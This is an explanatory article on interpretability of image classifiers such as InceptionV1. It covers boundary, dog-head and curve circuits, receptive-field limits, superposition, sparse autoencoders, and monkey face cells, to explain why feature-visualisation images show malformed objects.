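Images generated for the curve units reliably show curves, even when the search rewards variety. A search can therefore put a few short segments in the right places when the unit requires it, but this doesn't show that it could coordinate an animal's limbs across a whole image. The curves also have short lines sticking out of them, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that wheel spokes, the marks on clock faces or fur might be responsible.

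### Boundaries without objects

Photographs often show a sharp object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1's fourth layer that respond to this contrast. Each combines detectors for fine detail, H, with detectors for smooth areas, L. If all the weights have size 1, a unit that prefers detail on the left computes

`response = max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)`

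A hummingbird's feathers on the left and a blurred garden on the right might give 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. Feathers on both sides give 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, and a smooth wall also totals 0. If the bird and the garden swap sides, the sum is −2, which the network sets to zero.

The units also respond to this contrast within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen. Boundary detectors in the next layer therefore combine their output with other clues, such as edges, changes of colour and the ends of lines. These detectors respond in much the same way whichever side is sharp, so their response is evidence that something ends at that point but gives little information about which side the object is on.

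A boundary detector also can't distinguish the outline of a whole pepper from the outline of a piece. Cutting a pepper up and separating the pieces increases the total length of outline. A square pepper with sides of length 2 has an outline of length 8, but cutting it into four smaller squares gives a total of 16. Any later unit that simply adds up boundary responses will therefore respond more strongly to the pieces.

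Similar units exist outside InceptionV1, in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all about a third of the way through the network. The units' negative weights matter as much as their positive ones. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* emphasises inhibition from surrounding features and questions the usual account, in which networks build complex detectors from simpler parts.

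### Dog heads and cars

The clearest evidence that InceptionV1 encodes how larger parts are arranged is a four-layer circuit for dog heads. For three layers, separate sets of detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other. Some of these detectors respond to a head joined to a neck, but only if the head is on the correct side. The final units respond to heads facing either way.

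Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a much simpler method, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The circuit is therefore evidence against the *not learned* explanation, at least for dog heads in this network. But its existence doesn't show how much the class score for "beagle" depends on it. Eyes and fur also influence the later head detectors through more direct connections, and the article doesn't report how editing the circuit's weights affects the network's labels.

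Olah and colleagues describe the image generated for one of the final units as geometrically impossible. An invented example shows how such a unit could respond more strongly to an impossible head than to a possible one, even though earlier units distinguish left from right. Suppose the left detector responds with 5 to a left-facing head, the right detector responds with 5 to a right-facing head, and the final unit adds the two responses. Either head alone gives a total of 5. If an image combines both heads with a shared snout, and each detector loses 30% of its response to inhibition from the other, each still responds with 3.5. The total is 7, so the search favours the combined head. If each detector loses 60%, the total is only 4, and the search favours a single head.

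The strength of the inhibition thus determines which image is best, with a threshold of 50% in this example. The real weights inside the dog-head circuit also favour snouts that converge on the same point from both directions. This allows the final unit to recognise either view in a photograph, but it also makes a merged head easier to draw. If this happens in the real network, the image fits the *not required* explanation, because the network encodes the direction of the head but the unit that the search maximises does not require a single direction.

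A car detector a few layers after the curve detectors also responds to features by position, with windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part, so turning a car upside down should lower the detector's response. But the published description gives no limit on the number of wheels, so a long row of wheels under a long row of windows might activate it at least as strongly as a normal car.

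These circuits are consistent with the behavioural tests in which classifiers recognised badly rearranged objects. A class score combines many channels, and the channels for fur, wheels or single eyes may be enough to produce the right label without those that encode arrangement.

### What each layer could check in a hand

No one has published a comparable circuit for hands in InceptionV1, but the sizes of its receptive fields set limits on what each layer could check. The first filter is 7 pixels wide. A pooling step, another filter and a second pooling step follow, each three values wide, and then two layers with filters up to five wide. The widest receptive field in the fifth layer is

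`1 + 6 + 2×2 + 2×4 + 2×4 + 4×8 + 4×8 = 91 pixels`

Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide shows an open hand 120 pixels long from wrist to fingertip. The four fingers are each 14 pixels wide with 2-pixel gaps between them, so together they span 62 pixels.

| Stage | Widest receptive field | Could check | Could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 7 pixels | The direction of one side of a finger | Whether that side has a partner |
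| Third layer | 19 pixels | Two parallel sides and a rounded tip | Whether there is another finger two places along |
| Fourth layer | 59 pixels | Three neighbouring fingers | All four fingers at once |
| Fifth layer | 91 pixels | Four fingers side by side and where they join the palm | Fingertips and wrist at once |
| Sixth layer | 171 pixels | The whole hand, with thumb and wrist | Whether a hand at the far side of the image matches this one |
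| Final average | Whole image | How strongly each pattern appears overall | Where any of the patterns are |

From the seventh layer onwards, the widest receptive fields are wider than the image, so small receptive fields can't explain why a class score wouldn't depend on the layout of a hand. The later units can receive input from the whole hand, but they would have to learn which layouts are wrong.

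Counting fingers is especially difficult for a detector that adds up evidence. A unit with a weight of 1 at each of four finger positions has a response of 4 when four fingers are present. If its weight at the next position is 0, a fifth finger there doesn't change the response, and if the weight is 1, the response rises to 5. The extra finger lowers the response only if that weight is negative. For example, a weight of −2 lowers it to 2.

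That solution works only for one size and pose. If the hand moves closer to the camera, its fourth finger may land on the negative weight. The network would need many such detectors for different sizes, angles and amounts of bending, and a way to combine them. Learning all this would barely help it predict ImageNet's labels.

Closed outlines pose a similar problem. If a unit adds equal evidence from 20 stretches of the hand's outline, removing one stretch lowers its response by only 5%. A search could easily offset this by sharpening the other 19, so a finger that fades into the background would barely lower the response.

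Joining two correct parts doesn't guarantee a correct whole either. One unit in the fifth layer could detect fingers joined to a palm, and another a palm joined to a wrist, but both could respond correctly to an image where the palm has a wrist at each end. A later unit would have to combine their outputs to detect the error. After the final average, ten fingers on one hand can give the finger channel the same value as five on each of two hands, like the scattered features in the grid example.

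### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units respond to unrelated patterns. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, foxes and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether it detects a feature that cats and cars share, such as a shiny curve, and concluded that it doesn't. Images generated to activate the unit contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

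A single generated image may show only some of these patterns. *Feature Visualization* therefore generated several images at once and rewarded them for being different from one another, by adding the term

`diversity = − Σ cos(G_a, G_b)`

to the response. The sum runs over every pair of images a and b. G_a lists how strongly each pair of channels responds together in image a, as in texture synthesis. The cosine is 1 if two images have the same proportions of these joint responses, so the search raises the term by making the images less alike. For the mixed unit, the resulting set included cats, foxes and cars.

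Networks may form mixed units because they then need fewer units overall. InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer but no pure car detector in the next, where it spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. It causes little confusion on photographs as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together, because the network can use the other units to determine which is present.

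A search has no such restriction. If a mixed unit has a response of 6 to a cat's face and 5 to a car front, it might have a response of 9 to an image that fits both into its receptive field. The image that produces the strongest response is then a cat merged with a car, even if the network perfectly encodes the layout of each. This would be a fourth explanation for malformed images, but it applies mainly to images generated for single units, because a class score draws on many channels and the others can favour the cat or the car.

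### Separating the mixtures

Sparse autoencoders can recover the separate patterns from combinations of units by writing a layer's responses x as a sum of directions d:

`x ≈ b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + …`

Here b is a constant and each f is the strength of one feature. Suppose unit A responds equally to cats and cars, while unit B responds only to cats. A response of 5 from both units indicates a cat, while 5 from A and 0 from B indicates a car. Adding a cat to the image would then help a search that maximises A alone, but not one that maximises A minus B.

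In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's first five layers. The autoencoders produced curve features at several orientations that had no unit of their own. They also split a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations into three features, one for each orientation and a leftover one for both. Training for greater sparsity weakened the leftover feature and strengthened the other two. Another unit, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one.

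Gorton presents these results as examples and does not measure whether the generated images became more coherent. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes an earlier method and gives a more direct comparison, using a unit that responds to apples, sports and net-like patterns. The image generated for the unit was uninterpretable, but images generated for directions found by grouping the photographs that activated it most strongly looked more like the separate categories.

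Szokalski and Modrzejewski's human figure, which came from a feature of a diffusion model, also suggests this. But a purer target doesn't necessarily encode a whole object. According to *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), researchers have used autoencoders on vision models to find object parts, textures and attributes. A feature that responds only to eyes would still activate strongly on an image full of them.

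In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an autoencoder on the activations of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes. An image optimized from noise to activate the autoencoder's "golf ball" feature first developed circular shapes, then objects with the dimpled texture of golf balls. The autoencoder received the activations after the final average pooling, which discards their positions. Its features could therefore encode the arrangement of parts only if individual channels already did so before the pooling. Earlier layers would be a better place to look for features that join parts together.

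Most recent work evaluates features in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a feature by the similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger responses. Wider and sparser autoencoders score better. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that most explanations only show the images with the highest responses, which can fail if a feature depends on widely separated parts of an image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) changes a feature's strength inside the network and has a language model describe the effect. A feature could do well on any of these tests and still produce scattered parts in a search.

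### Face cells in monkeys

Brains contain cells that seem to detect whole objects, and images synthesised to activate them have a similar problem. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) recorded from cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. They counted a cell as a face cell if, after they subtracted its background activity, it responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects.

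A generator network produced images, the monkey viewed them, and electrodes measured the cell's firing rate. A genetic algorithm kept the images that produced the highest firing rates, varied them and repeated the process. This search used no gradients, so the checkerboard patterns that gradients introduce in searches on classifiers can't have caused any defects in the images.

The images activated face cells about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One cell fired 64 times a second for its synthesised images, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces. The researchers then showed the images to people for 200 milliseconds and asked whether they contained a face.

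| Images | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% |
| Faces redrawn by the same generator | 84% |
| Synthesised for face cells | 19% |
| Synthesised for other cells | 11% |

The second row is a control showing that the generator could draw recognisable faces, so its style can't account for most of the drop to 19%. People asked to click on the mouth also disagreed much more about its location in the synthesised images than in the redrawn faces. This comparison is the closest the study comes to testing arrangement, although people may also have disagreed because there was no mouth.

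Bardon and colleagues conclude that face cells respond to visual features correlated with faces, not to the category of faces itself. The cells responded more strongly to photographs that people rated as more face-like, even among photographs that contained no faces. This relationship did not hold for the synthesised images, which people rated only slightly more face-like than ordinary objects.

Much as in classifiers, a response that reliably separates faces from other things in photographs can be just as high for an image with no recognisable face. But the viewers were human and the cells came from monkeys, which might see the images differently. The study also searched for the preferred images of single cells or small groups, but many cells together could encode the layout of a face even if no single cell needs that layout to respond. In InceptionV1, for example, the left and right dog-head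 detectors together encode which way the head faces, which the final dog-head unit discards.
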